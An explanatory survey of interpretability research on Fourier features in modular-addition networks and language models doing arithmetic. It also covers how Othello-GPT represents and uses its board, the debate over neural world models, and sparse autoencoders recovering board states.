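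The theorem requires at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, or 448 for *p* = 113. Any network of that width with the largest possible margin has two properties:

- In every neuron, *u*, *v* and *w* are cosines of the same frequency, and the phase of *w* is the sum of the phases of *u* and *v*.
- Every frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The theorem also assumes that the network trains on the whole addition table, so it does not address unseen pairs or grokking. It measures weight size by adding up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so a fixed total can be divided among neurons in any proportion. Finally, the theorem describes the best possible network and does not prove that gradient descent finds it.

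In experiments with *p* = 71 and 500 neurons, gradient descent concentrated almost all of each neuron's weight energy at one frequency when the network used squared inputs and the matching penalty. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty, the share was about 90%. Both networks had neurons of every frequency.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, more than 448, yet it relies on five frequencies rather than 56. The theorem therefore correctly predicts that the network uses waves, but not that it uses so few. The theorem is a better fit for the networks of McCracken and colleagues that had one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, in which the number of frequencies was about half the modulus.

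Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to sums of *k* numbers in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*. A width of 2<sup>2*k*−2</sup>(*p* − 1) neurons is then sufficient, which is 2,944 for four numbers mod 47. A trained network of that size had the predicted single-frequency neurons. The researchers also found waves in the attention matrices of one-layer transformers, which the proof does not cover.

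### Competition between frequencies

He and colleagues studied how a neuron gets from random weights to a single frequency. Their main experiments used *p* = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron started with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with one.

For every frequency in a neuron, let α be its size in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let *D* be the misalignment, which is twice the input wave's phase minus the output wave's phase. The factor of two comes from using the same input weights for both numbers, so *D* = 0 is the phase condition from the margin theorem. While the weights are small, training approximately follows

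dα/d*t* = 2*p* αβ cos *D*
dβ/d*t* = *p* α² cos *D*
d*D*/d*t* = −*p*(4β − α²/β) sin *D*.

The equations for one frequency don't involve any other, so all the frequencies in a neuron grow or shrink independently. A well-aligned frequency grows quickly, while one whose phases are more than a quarter turn out of line shrinks until they have moved closer together. A frequency also grows faster as it gets larger. Suppose two perfectly aligned frequencies start at sizes 1.1 and 1, with α = √2β for both. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only tenfold, and the ratio between them is 11 to 1.

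He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights set each frequency's initial size and alignment. They prove that among frequencies that start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment ends up largest. In simulations that varied both size and alignment, frequencies that started larger and better aligned ended up larger.

This would explain why key frequencies look arbitrary and change from run to run. In the simplified network, one could predict each neuron's winning frequency from the starting weights. This result does not extend to a transformer's key frequencies, which also depend on attention and a trainable embedding.

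The theory assumes squared inputs, small starting weights and training on the full table. To check that squaring can stand in for ReLU, He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |*x*|, *x*² and *x*⁴, but with *x* or *x*³ it fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers. ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and the trained network evidently depends on the |*x*| part. They also show that, while the weights are small, reducing the loss is nearly the same as increasing the average margin. This connects the competition to the earlier theorem, although that theorem uses the smallest margin rather than the average.

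### How many neurons combine into one answer

A neuron with a single frequency does not give a clean answer. For inputs *a* and *b*, and with squared inputs, its contribution to the logit of *c* is proportional to

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + 2cos(*wc* + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4φ)],

where φ is the phase of its input wave. The first cosine in the brackets is the Clock's score. The other two depend on φ and can favour wrong answers. In the trained networks, the neurons at each frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so these unwanted terms cancel when the output layer adds the neurons together. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

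The factor in front causes the same weakness as in the Pizza algorithm, and using every frequency does not completely remove it. If all frequencies are equally represented, the logits have a peak at *a* + *b* and two false peaks, half as high, at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 3 + 5 mod 23, the main peak is at 8 and the false peaks are at 6 and 10. Softmax makes the false peaks harmless once the weights are large enough.

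### The single-neuron counterexample

Even if neurons develop almost independently early in training, a neuron trained on its own need not settle on a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows this for a ReLU neuron that is active on at least one pair at the start and is trained on the full table without weight decay. The probability that its weights, apart from their overall size, converge to a single frequency is less than 1.

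Memana's neuron starts out active on only one pair, 0 and 0, for which the right answer is 0. Its output weights favour every other answer, so its activity increases the loss. Training corrects the output weights but also lowers the neuron's activity on the pair. If the output weights start out wrong enough, the activity reaches zero before they are corrected. ReLU then outputs zero for every pair, so the neuron's gradient is zero and its weights stop changing.

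Each list of frozen weights has one value at 0 and another everywhere else. This is a constant plus a spike at 0, so every nonzero frequency has the same share of the energy, 2/(*p* − 1), which is half for *p* = 5 and 1.8% for *p* = 113. Small changes to the starting weights lead to a similar result, so the failure has a positive probability when the starting weights are normally distributed.

An appendix, which Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, gives an example of a neuron that never dies. It memorises one entry of the table while its weights grow without limit, and its spectrum is just as flat. The appendix also shows the same failure with ordinary gradient descent at a fixed step size and with smooth versions of ReLU that still have an exact dead zone. The question remains open for activations that are positive everywhere, such as softplus, and the results do not cover momentum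 or the Adam optimiser.

The counterexample refutes the claim that training almost surely drives any initially active ReLU neuron to one frequency. It is consistent with the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, which needs at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons. It is also consistent with the proofs of He and colleagues that use squared inputs, which have no dead zone, but it limits how far those proofs extend to ReLU. Small starting weights would not prevent the failure, because Memana's construction works at any scale.

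The probability of starting with exactly one active pair is positive, but it would be very small for *p* = 113 because random weights typically make a neuron active on about half of all pairs. A single neuron also can't learn the addition table, and in a wide network the other neurons can make up for a dead one. With weight decay, the dead neuron's weights would also shrink to zero.

### Deriving the waves from the data

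The analysis by He and colleagues begins by writing the weights as waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this assumes the Fourier basis, and they derive the basis from the training data instead.

Fix the first number at *x*. The second number *y* then determines the answer, *y* + *x*, so the addition table acts as a shift by *x*. Wang and colleagues show that, for small weights, these shifts determine the main part of the gradient. The derivation then looks for patterns that a shift changes only by a constant factor. Such a pattern *F* must satisfy

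*F*(*y* + 1) = ω*F*(*y*).

After *p* steps the pattern returns to its starting value, so ω<sup>*p*</sup> = 1. The only patterns that satisfy this are the complex waves of the Fourier basis. Every shift multiplies each of these waves by a constant, so when the weights are written in terms of them, the equations for different frequencies separate.

Weight decay adds a threshold to the competition. A neuron survives only if one of its frequencies grows fast enough to overcome the decay. In experiments with some wrong training labels, most neurons shrank towards zero, while those that grew had most of their weight energy at one frequency. The strength of the decay had a large effect:

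| Weight decay | Result with 10% of training labels randomised |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, 0% on unseen pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all training labels and nearly all unseen pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Training does not converge |

The derivation assumes small starting weights and an activation that is smooth near zero. ReLU is not smooth there, but these experiments used GELU, a similar activation that is.

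### When the features form

The margin theorem describes a finished solution but not when it appears. Nanda and colleagues had found that the circuit forms while the training loss is nearly flat. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured this more directly by calculating the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on the sum *a* + *b*.

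They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition mod 31 and decided before the runs began to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that period, every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%, while the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

The researchers also repeatedly fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only training pairs. With this refitted layer, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90% more than 3,000 updates before the original network's did. So the hidden layer was already useful for general addition while the network's own output layer still gave wrong answers.

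Even the maximum-margin network has a Fourier fraction of only 0.4, because squaring two waves also produces terms that don't depend on the sum. A fraction of 0.12 is therefore not as low as it sounds. The measure counts any function of *a* + *b*, so it doesn't show whether each neuron has a single frequency. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also used an unusual training rule with steps of fixed length, so the weights keep moving even when the gradient is small.

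He and colleagues found signs of the waves even earlier, during memorisation. All the frequencies in a neuron grow at that stage, but at different rates, which produces a blurred Fourier solution that fits only the training data. Weight decay later removes the weaker frequencies.

### Whether the solution could have been predicted

The main ingredients of the margin argument existed before anyone looked inside these networks. The theorem that links small penalties to large margins dates from 2019, and Fourier analysis on cyclic groups is much older. A theorist could have combined them to predict waves in an idealised network. But Morwani and colleagues combined them in 2023 to explain findings by Nanda and colleagues that they called "unexpected and intriguing", so they already knew which basis to use and what kind of solution the proof had to produce.

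A better test of prediction is to derive the structure a model should learn on a new task before training it. Wang and colleagues tried this with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, and report that their experiments showed the predicted frequency. However, XOR is closely related to modular addition, because both are group operations.

### Ordinary addition in language models

Once researchers knew about the waves, they could look for them in networks not trained on modular arithmetic. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of the test questions right.

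Researchers converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits for the possible answers, then took the Fourier transform across those answers. They found strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the logits of all even numbers, and another raised the logits of numbers ending in 8. Waves with longer periods raised the logits of all numbers near 108.

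The fast and slow waves complement each other. On a wave of period 520 that peaks at 108, the score for 107 is 0.99993 of the maximum, so a tiny error in position would change the answer. A wave of period 2 separates 107 from 108 completely but gives 108 and 208 the same score. For this question, the five strongest waves were enough to identify the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model uses these waves by removing either the slow ones or the fast ones (those with periods of roughly 10 or less) from the layers' outputs. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

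| Layers filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors are stronger evidence for this interpretation than the accuracy alone. Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers produced answers that were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing the fast waves from attention produced answers that were off by less than 6. Attention therefore contributes most to the last digit, and the MLP layers estimate the size of the sum. The division isn't complete, since removing the fast waves from both does far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

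The Fourier features came from pre-training on text. The pre-trained model's number embeddings already contained the same periods, as did those of other language models. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy without any prominent high-frequency features, and many of its errors were off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it used fixed number embeddings from the pre-trained model.

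Training on addition therefore does not always produce Fourier features. Ordinary sums do not wrap around, so a network can approximate them with a smooth estimate of size. The periods also differ from the arbitrary frequencies of the modular networks, because periods of 2, 5 and 10 are useful for numbers written in base ten.

Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they had shown four worked examples but not trained further. They had no access to the activations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, so they examined those models' mistakes. All the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those from PaLM-2, were off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for waves, because a model that added digit by digit and failed to carry would make the same kind of error.

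### Helices and heuristics

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) makes a stronger claim about three mid-sized language models, which is that they use the Clock algorithm. The models represent numbers on what the paper calls a generalised helix. An ordinary helix goes around a circle while rising steadily, like a spiral staircase. The generalised version has several circles with different periods, so a number *a* has the coordinates

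*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), with a cosine and sine for each period *T*.

Decimal notation works in a similar way, since the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the last two digits repeat every 100.

In principle, a model could add using only the rising coordinate, as a slide rule adds lengths. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* conjectures that models use the circles because they are more accurate. Preliminary results for GPT-J suggest that noise in its linear representation would make the slide-rule method considerably less accurate. This is consistent with the off-by-one errors that Zhou and colleagues saw in a model without fast waves.

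*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes instead that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In this account, there is no single procedure for addition. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, and their combined effect produces the answer. One neuron in layer 30, for example, most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". The paper assigns it two heuristics, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results between 4 and 6. The match is loose, because the ten numbers the neuron promotes most also include 948 and 891, which fit neither heuristic.

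Some of the disagreement may be about how to describe the same features. Any rule that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, and Zhou and colleagues found four of those five. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 could count as a heuristic or as a combination of Fourier features. A preference for answers in a certain range can look like a slow wave. The Clock claim is more specific, because it requires the model to compute the angle for the sum from the angles for the two inputs. Finding periodic features would not be enough to show that, just as finding representations in the permutation networks did not show that they multiplied matrices.

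## How the Othello network computes and uses the relative board

Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" let researchers trace how Othello-GPT builds its board. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the dot product of the stream with one square's "mine" direction splits into one term per component, unlike the output of a nonlinear probe. A large term suggests that the component helped to set that square's state.

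### Empty squares and who played where

The list of moves shows which squares are empty, and Nanda and colleagues found from the weights that attention heads in the first layer pass this information on. A head takes the embedding of an earlier move, multiplies it by two fixed matrices and adds the result to the stream at the current position. They calculated this vector for each of the 60 playable squares and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, so the heads in effect mark a square as played by adding a vector close to the negative of "empty".

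This explains why a probe can tell empty squares from filled ones almost perfectly straight after these heads, but not before them.

Two heads in the first layer attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and three others attend only to the opponent's. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the move A4 with another legal move in 4,569 partial games, different heads responded depending on which player had played A4.

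The first layer can therefore supply a record of whether the player to move or the opponent placed each disc. As *How High Is 0.6?* showed, this record lacks much of the information in the full board because it leaves out the flips.

### Discs that have just flipped

Nanda and colleagues found that the network also has a direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move flipped the disc there. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would be highly accurate. They therefore reported the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and wrongly labels few others as flipped. The score rose from 74.8% at the first stage of the network to 97.1% at the sixth.

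In the relative encoding, a disc's label changes whenever the turn passes, unless the disc has just flipped, as the one on D4 did in the opening traced earlier. A disc that has just flipped is therefore always "theirs", whereas without the flip it would be "mine".

The researchers tested whether the network uses the "flipped" direction. They picked a disc that had just flipped, subtracted its "flipped" direction from the residual stream, and compared the predicted moves with those that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The direction clearly affects the predictions, though adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction had left only 0.10 errors.

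In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the effect of a flip without editing anything. In each of 1,000 positions, they compared two legal moves by the same player, one that flipped a single disc and one that left it unflipped. The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" on that disc differed by about 14 logits between the two moves.

It is less clear why the network represents flips separately. A program could store the board and apply the flips after every move, but that takes up to 60 updates in a row, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues called the flip feature unexpected and regarded it as a hint about how the network computes the rest of the board.

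### Many local rules

In 2024, Lin, Karvonen and colleagues examined how individual neurons write to the network's representation of the board. They found many independent rules, each covering a few squares. Their best guess was that the network has no single compact procedure for working out the board, although they could not rule one out.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives an example from that work. Neuron 421 in the second layer roughly follows this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

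The rule is right in the standard case. If B4 and C4 held discs of the player now to move, and D4 held one of the opponent's, the opponent's move to A4 traps the two discs, and A4, B4 and C4 all become "theirs". But the rule depends only on whether B4 and C4 are occupied. If B4 already belonged to the opponent, C4 belonged to the player now to move, and the move to A4 was legal because of a diagonal, C4 stays "mine" but the rule marks it "theirs".

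Something else in the network must correct such mistakes, since the final board is over 99% accurate. This fits what Lin and colleagues also observed, that the network often strengthens and weakens its encoding of a square several times across the layers.

The network may therefore compute the board accurately without containing anything that corresponds to the general rule for flipping. A programmer would write that rule once and apply it in eight directions from any square, whereas the network, according to Lin and colleagues, has separate parts for particular lines at particular places on the board.

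### Neurons for particular legal moves

Once the board is in the residual stream, later neurons can use it to find legal moves. Neuron L5N1393, which led Nanda to the relative encoding, is one of these. Lin and colleagues found more in the fifth to seventh layers, each corresponding to a pattern of discs that makes some move legal.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automated the search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. The method has three steps:

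1. Describe each position with 320 facts: whether each square is mine, theirs or empty, which square the last player chose, and which discs just flipped.
2. For each neuron, train a tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation from at most four questions in a row.
3. Collect the paths through the tree that end in high activation. Each path is a list of conditions joined by "and", and the neuron's rule is that at least one of the lists holds.

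A user can then enter a pattern, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", and get back the neurons whose rules it satisfies. (This is the pattern Nanda had found by hand, with columns counted from 0.)

In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Weighted sums of the same facts did worse, as one would expect if the neurons respond to combinations. When the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance dropped sharply.

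A more specific test used two patterns for each square, either of which makes a move there legal. The researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with control positions where only the other was.

| Effect on the legal move | Pattern's own positions | Control positions |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit, all 60 squares | 1.61 | 0.72 |
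| Falls below a tenth of its probability, all 60 squares | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Falls below a hundredth, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Falls below a hundredth, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons affect their own pattern more than the control, as their rules predict. The tenfold difference in the last row is the most favourable figure, and the researchers left out the 12 squares nearest the centre after seeing weaker results there. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without these neurons, so the network has other ways of finding it. The trees don't capture rules with more than four conditions or anything that several neurons compute jointly.

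The many rules appear to share one board. The main evidence is the retraining test described earlier, in which deleting the first probe's directions reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 33%. The rules that write to the board therefore probably use the same directions as the rules that read from it.

### Legal moves before a correct board

If the network always computed the board before the moves, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by applying their probes and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at every layer. They recorded the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct and the first at which the most probable moves were exactly the legal ones.

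From about move 30, the network sometimes computed the correct moves before the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal.

Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict legal moves with a shortcut. Nanda and colleagues suggested that it might, for example, combine "empty" with a feature for being surrounded by certain discs. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. The network may not need a perfect board by then, or it may have learned the shortcut because a perfect board is hard to compute.

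The board still matters at this stage, because editing it in late positions changed the predicted moves correctly. Early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

### Squares and colours as separate factors

The linear probes treat the board as 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares, without relating "C4 is mine" to "C5 is mine" or "C4 is theirs". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tested whether these directions can be built from shared representations of squares and colours (mine, theirs or empty).

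The idea is to give each square a vector *r* and each colour a vector *f*. The table *r f*ᵀ, which contains every product of an entry of *r* with an entry of *f*, represents that colour on that square. The sum of these tables represents the whole board.

A board with two squares is enough to show how it works. Let the squares be *r*₁ = (1, 0) and *r*₂ = (0, 1), and let the colours be

mine = (1, 1), theirs = (1, −1), empty = (−1, 0).

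The first number separates filled squares from empty ones, and the second separates mine from theirs. If square 1 is mine and square 2 is empty, the sum is a table *B* with the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0). To read a square, multiply *B* by the square's vector and then by each colour's vector:

| Square | Score for mine | Score for theirs | Score for empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **2** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | **1** |

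Adding *r*₁(theirs − mine)ᵀ gives the disc on square 1 to the opponent by changing the first row to (1, −1). Combining the same colour difference with any other square's vector would flip the disc on that square.

In the real probe, training sets the square and colour vectors and a matrix *M* that maps the residual stream to *B*. With 52 numbers per square vector and two per colour vector, the probe was about 99% accurate. The colour vectors separated empty squares from filled ones and my discs from theirs, much as in the example. When edits used this structure to change one or several discs, the network's predicted moves had almost no errors.

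The probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. The ordinary probes could drop to 65,536 without changing their output, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't affect the softmax, so two directions per square are enough for three answers. The rest of the reduction comes from representing the 64 squares in 52 dimensions.

The square vectors provide better evidence of structure. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. It explained only 24% when random codes for the same boards replaced the network's activations, and 3% when the boards' colours were also chosen at random.

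The paper finds that the network's directions can be written compactly as squares multiplied by colours, but it does not claim that the network itself does this multiplication. Someone had to guess the form in advance, just as someone had to guess the labels "mine" and "theirs".

### Networks trained on two games

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, asked what happens to the board when a network has to learn two sets of rules. They trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT on games from ordinary Othello mixed with games from one variant:

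- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. The results differ from Othello only when a line has three or more trapped discs.
- In DelFlank, the discs start spread out, a player may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the move tokens scrambled, so that a token that means one square in Othello means another in Iago.

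Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" for every game. Editing the board for one game using the directions from a probe trained on the other worked almost as well as using the matching probe, so the networks did not keep two separate boards.

The Iago result is the clearest evidence that the network's encoding of the board doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03, no better than random directions. After the best rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The researchers also ran the network on an Othello game, applied a single rotation to the residual stream at one layer, and got nearly perfect predictions for the matching Iago game. This worked at every layer except the last.

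The same list of moves can be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the directions for the two games differed most on the squares where the boards were most likely to differ. In the last layer, the probability that the boards differed on a square explained 95% of the variance in the differences between directions.

They traced the choice between the games to a short path. The fourth layer's MLP writes a signal on the squares where the two boards conflict, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. Before any move had settled which game it was, 48% of the probability that the network placed on moves legal in only one game went to Othello moves. Pushing the path towards Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. A similar push through another head in the same layer had no effect.

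The DelFlank network behaves differently. A random DelFlank game is almost never still legal in Othello after 12 moves, so a longer move list that fits both games almost certainly comes from Othello. On such lists, a probe for the Othello board was about 99% accurate, while one for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%. The network seems to select one game early and largely stop representing the other game's board.

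The experiments used pairs of games in equal proportions and a single network design, so they don't show how a network would handle many sets of rules or a set that appears rarely.

### Illegal moves

A network might represent the board accurately and still make illegal moves when it generates a whole game. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 885 of them were legal throughout.

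That is roughly one illegal move in 500. The first Othello study reported a lower rate, 0.01%, but it checked only the most probable move, and sampling sometimes picks an improbable one. According to the paper's appendix, the chance of at least one illegal move up to move 58 is 7.1%. The main text describes this figure as the chance of an illegal move at move 58.

Cao and colleagues then took games of random legal moves and replaced one move with one of three kinds of illegal move: on an occupied square, on an empty square where it trapped nothing, or on a square that would have been legal for the other player. The last kind would become legal if every "mine" and "theirs" on the board changed places.

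A linear probe on the residual stream at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A four-way probe that also classified the kind of violation was 78% accurate, where chance is 25%. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although empty squares are the easiest part of the board to read. This may be because the probe reads the activations after the move, when the square is filled whether or not the move was legal. The activations for a played square may be similar whether its token has occurred once or twice.

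Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labels, by measuring how far the residual stream moves from one turn to the next. It tends to move unusually little after an illegal move. A score based on this distance ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the threshold they chose, it also flagged 37% of legal moves. Neither result shows that the network uses its information about legality to choose moves, because they did not edit the activations.

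### The dispute over world models

Researchers disagree about whether all this amounts to a world model, partly because they define the term differently. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition based on probes, under which a network has a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified state of the world. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases, and there is a good case that Othello-GPT meets them.

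| Condition | Meaning | Evidence in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the state from the input | A linear probe gets 98.6% of squares right from the activations and 80.8% from a record of placed discs |
| Emergent | No simple function can read the state from the output | Different boards can allow the same moves, so the legal moves don't determine the board |
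| Causal | The state affects the output | Editing the board changes the predicted moves to match |

The strongest evidence that the network uses an internal board comes from editing that board. The edits work even for boards that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain if the network has only memorised statistics about lists of moves. MetaOthello also reports that a network can use the same board representation for two games and two sets of tokens.

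Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave a network's performance out of their definition. They point out that a program could predict every next board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and they don't think it would help to say that such a program has a model of the game. They also leave out the effects of actions, so a network can meet the definition without any general rule for how a move changes the board. All three had worked on the first Othello study, and their definition fits the evidence they had looked for there.

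The opposing argument is that if the network computes the board using the local rules that Lin and colleagues found, it may fail on positions where those rules don't apply. Its board may then be closer to a summary of common situations than to a model of Othello. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept part of this argument. They write that Othello-GPT has a world model but also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics", so the world model only partly explains its behaviour.

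The local rules describe how the network computes the board, so they don't show that the board is absent or unused. They are evidence against the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a general form. The late-game shortcuts are more direct evidence that the board doesn't fully explain how the network finds legal moves, because late in the game the correct moves can appear before a correct board does.

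Tests of transfer raise a different objection. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) adapt a trained network to new, artificial tasks generated from a proposed world model, then check whether it generalises consistently with that model. For Othello, such a task might assign a new label to each board position. A network that relied on the board should then give the same label to two move sequences that reach the same position, even if the new training included only one of them.

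Across several domains, Vafa and colleagues found that networks could do very well at their original task without this tendency. In their clearest example, networks trained on the paths of orbiting bodies predicted those paths well but consistently failed to apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks. They behaved as if they had learned heuristics specific to each task.

Cao and colleagues cite related evidence that Vafa, Chen and colleagues published in 2024. An Othello network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same position. It also produced mostly invalid games when even a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones.

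Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can mostly memorise and still choose legal moves almost perfectly, with a board that probes can read almost perfectly. The championship network is a poor example of this, because in the first Othello study its most probable move was illegal about 5% of the time, and even the best nonlinear probe misread more than 9% of its squares. On this test, the network trained on random games, which has the accurate board, did not show the same failure, as one would expect from the two networks' probe results.

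The transfer tests are harder to reconcile with the probes, but they measure something different. A linear probe succeeds if the board is easy to read from the activations, whatever else they contain, while a transfer test succeeds only if further training relies on the board rather than on other features that also fit the new examples. Training a network to list legal moves need not make it favour the board over, say, the set of legal moves itself.

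Othello-GPT has a world model in the weaker sense, which is enough for reading or editing the network's state. Accurate probes and successful edits are not enough to show that it has one in the stronger sense, which is the sense needed to expect that a world model will let the network cope with a new task.

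## Whether methods without labels can find such concepts

A linear probe could find "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT only after someone had thought of those labels. Other methods analyse activations without labels and return a list of directions or patterns for a person to interpret. Researchers have tested several of them on board-game networks, mostly by checking how many known facts about the board appear in the list. This tests whether a method can recover concepts that people already have. Discovering a new concept is harder, because someone who doesn't have the concept must also recognise it in the output.

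### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 of them on a chess network and as many on Othello-GPT. Their standard version computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>(*x* − *b*<sub>d</sub>) + *b*<sub>e</sub>)
*x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>.

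The residual stream vector *x* has 512 entries, while *f* has 4,096 or 8,192. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of *W*<sub>d</sub>, which has length 1, is that feature's direction. The vectors *b*<sub>d</sub> and *b*<sub>e</sub> are constant offsets. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖ + λ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalises active features, so most features stay at zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two terms, neither of which uses the board state.

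The result is a numbered list of unnamed features. A person can look at the positions where a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. Alternatively, a program can compare every feature with a list of candidate concepts and report the best matches. The second method needs labels, but only after training.

### Recovering the Othello board

An early test in 2024, which Cao and colleagues cite, found only 9 of 180 board-state features. The test used an SAE with 1,024 features and counted a square's state as found if a single feature could classify it with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active on a random position with the property than on a random position without it. (There are 192 square states, but even linear probes missed this threshold for the 12 that belong to the central squares.)

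All nine features detected empty squares, which are the easiest part of the board to read. The count rose to 33 after changes to the SAE's design and the choice of layer. The Othello network tested was weak, making illegal predictions about 5% of the time, but another group reported very similar results on the original Othello-GPT.

Karvonen and colleagues used two scores that treat combinations of squares differently. Both are based on F1 scores, which penalise missed cases as well as false alarms.

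- For coverage, they find the single feature that best predicts each square state, then average those features' F1 scores.
- For board reconstruction, they use 1,000 games to label each feature with every square state that is present at least 95% of the time when the feature is active. They then rebuild the boards of 1,000 other games from the labels of the active features and calculate F1 for the result.

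Suppose a feature is active only when D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine", which is true in a tenth of the positions where E2 is "mine". The feature has perfect precision for E2 but misses 90% of the cases, so its F1 for E2 is only 0.18. It adds little to coverage but is useful for reconstruction, because other features can supply the missing cases.

The table gives the best scores for each method.

| Method | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
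|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

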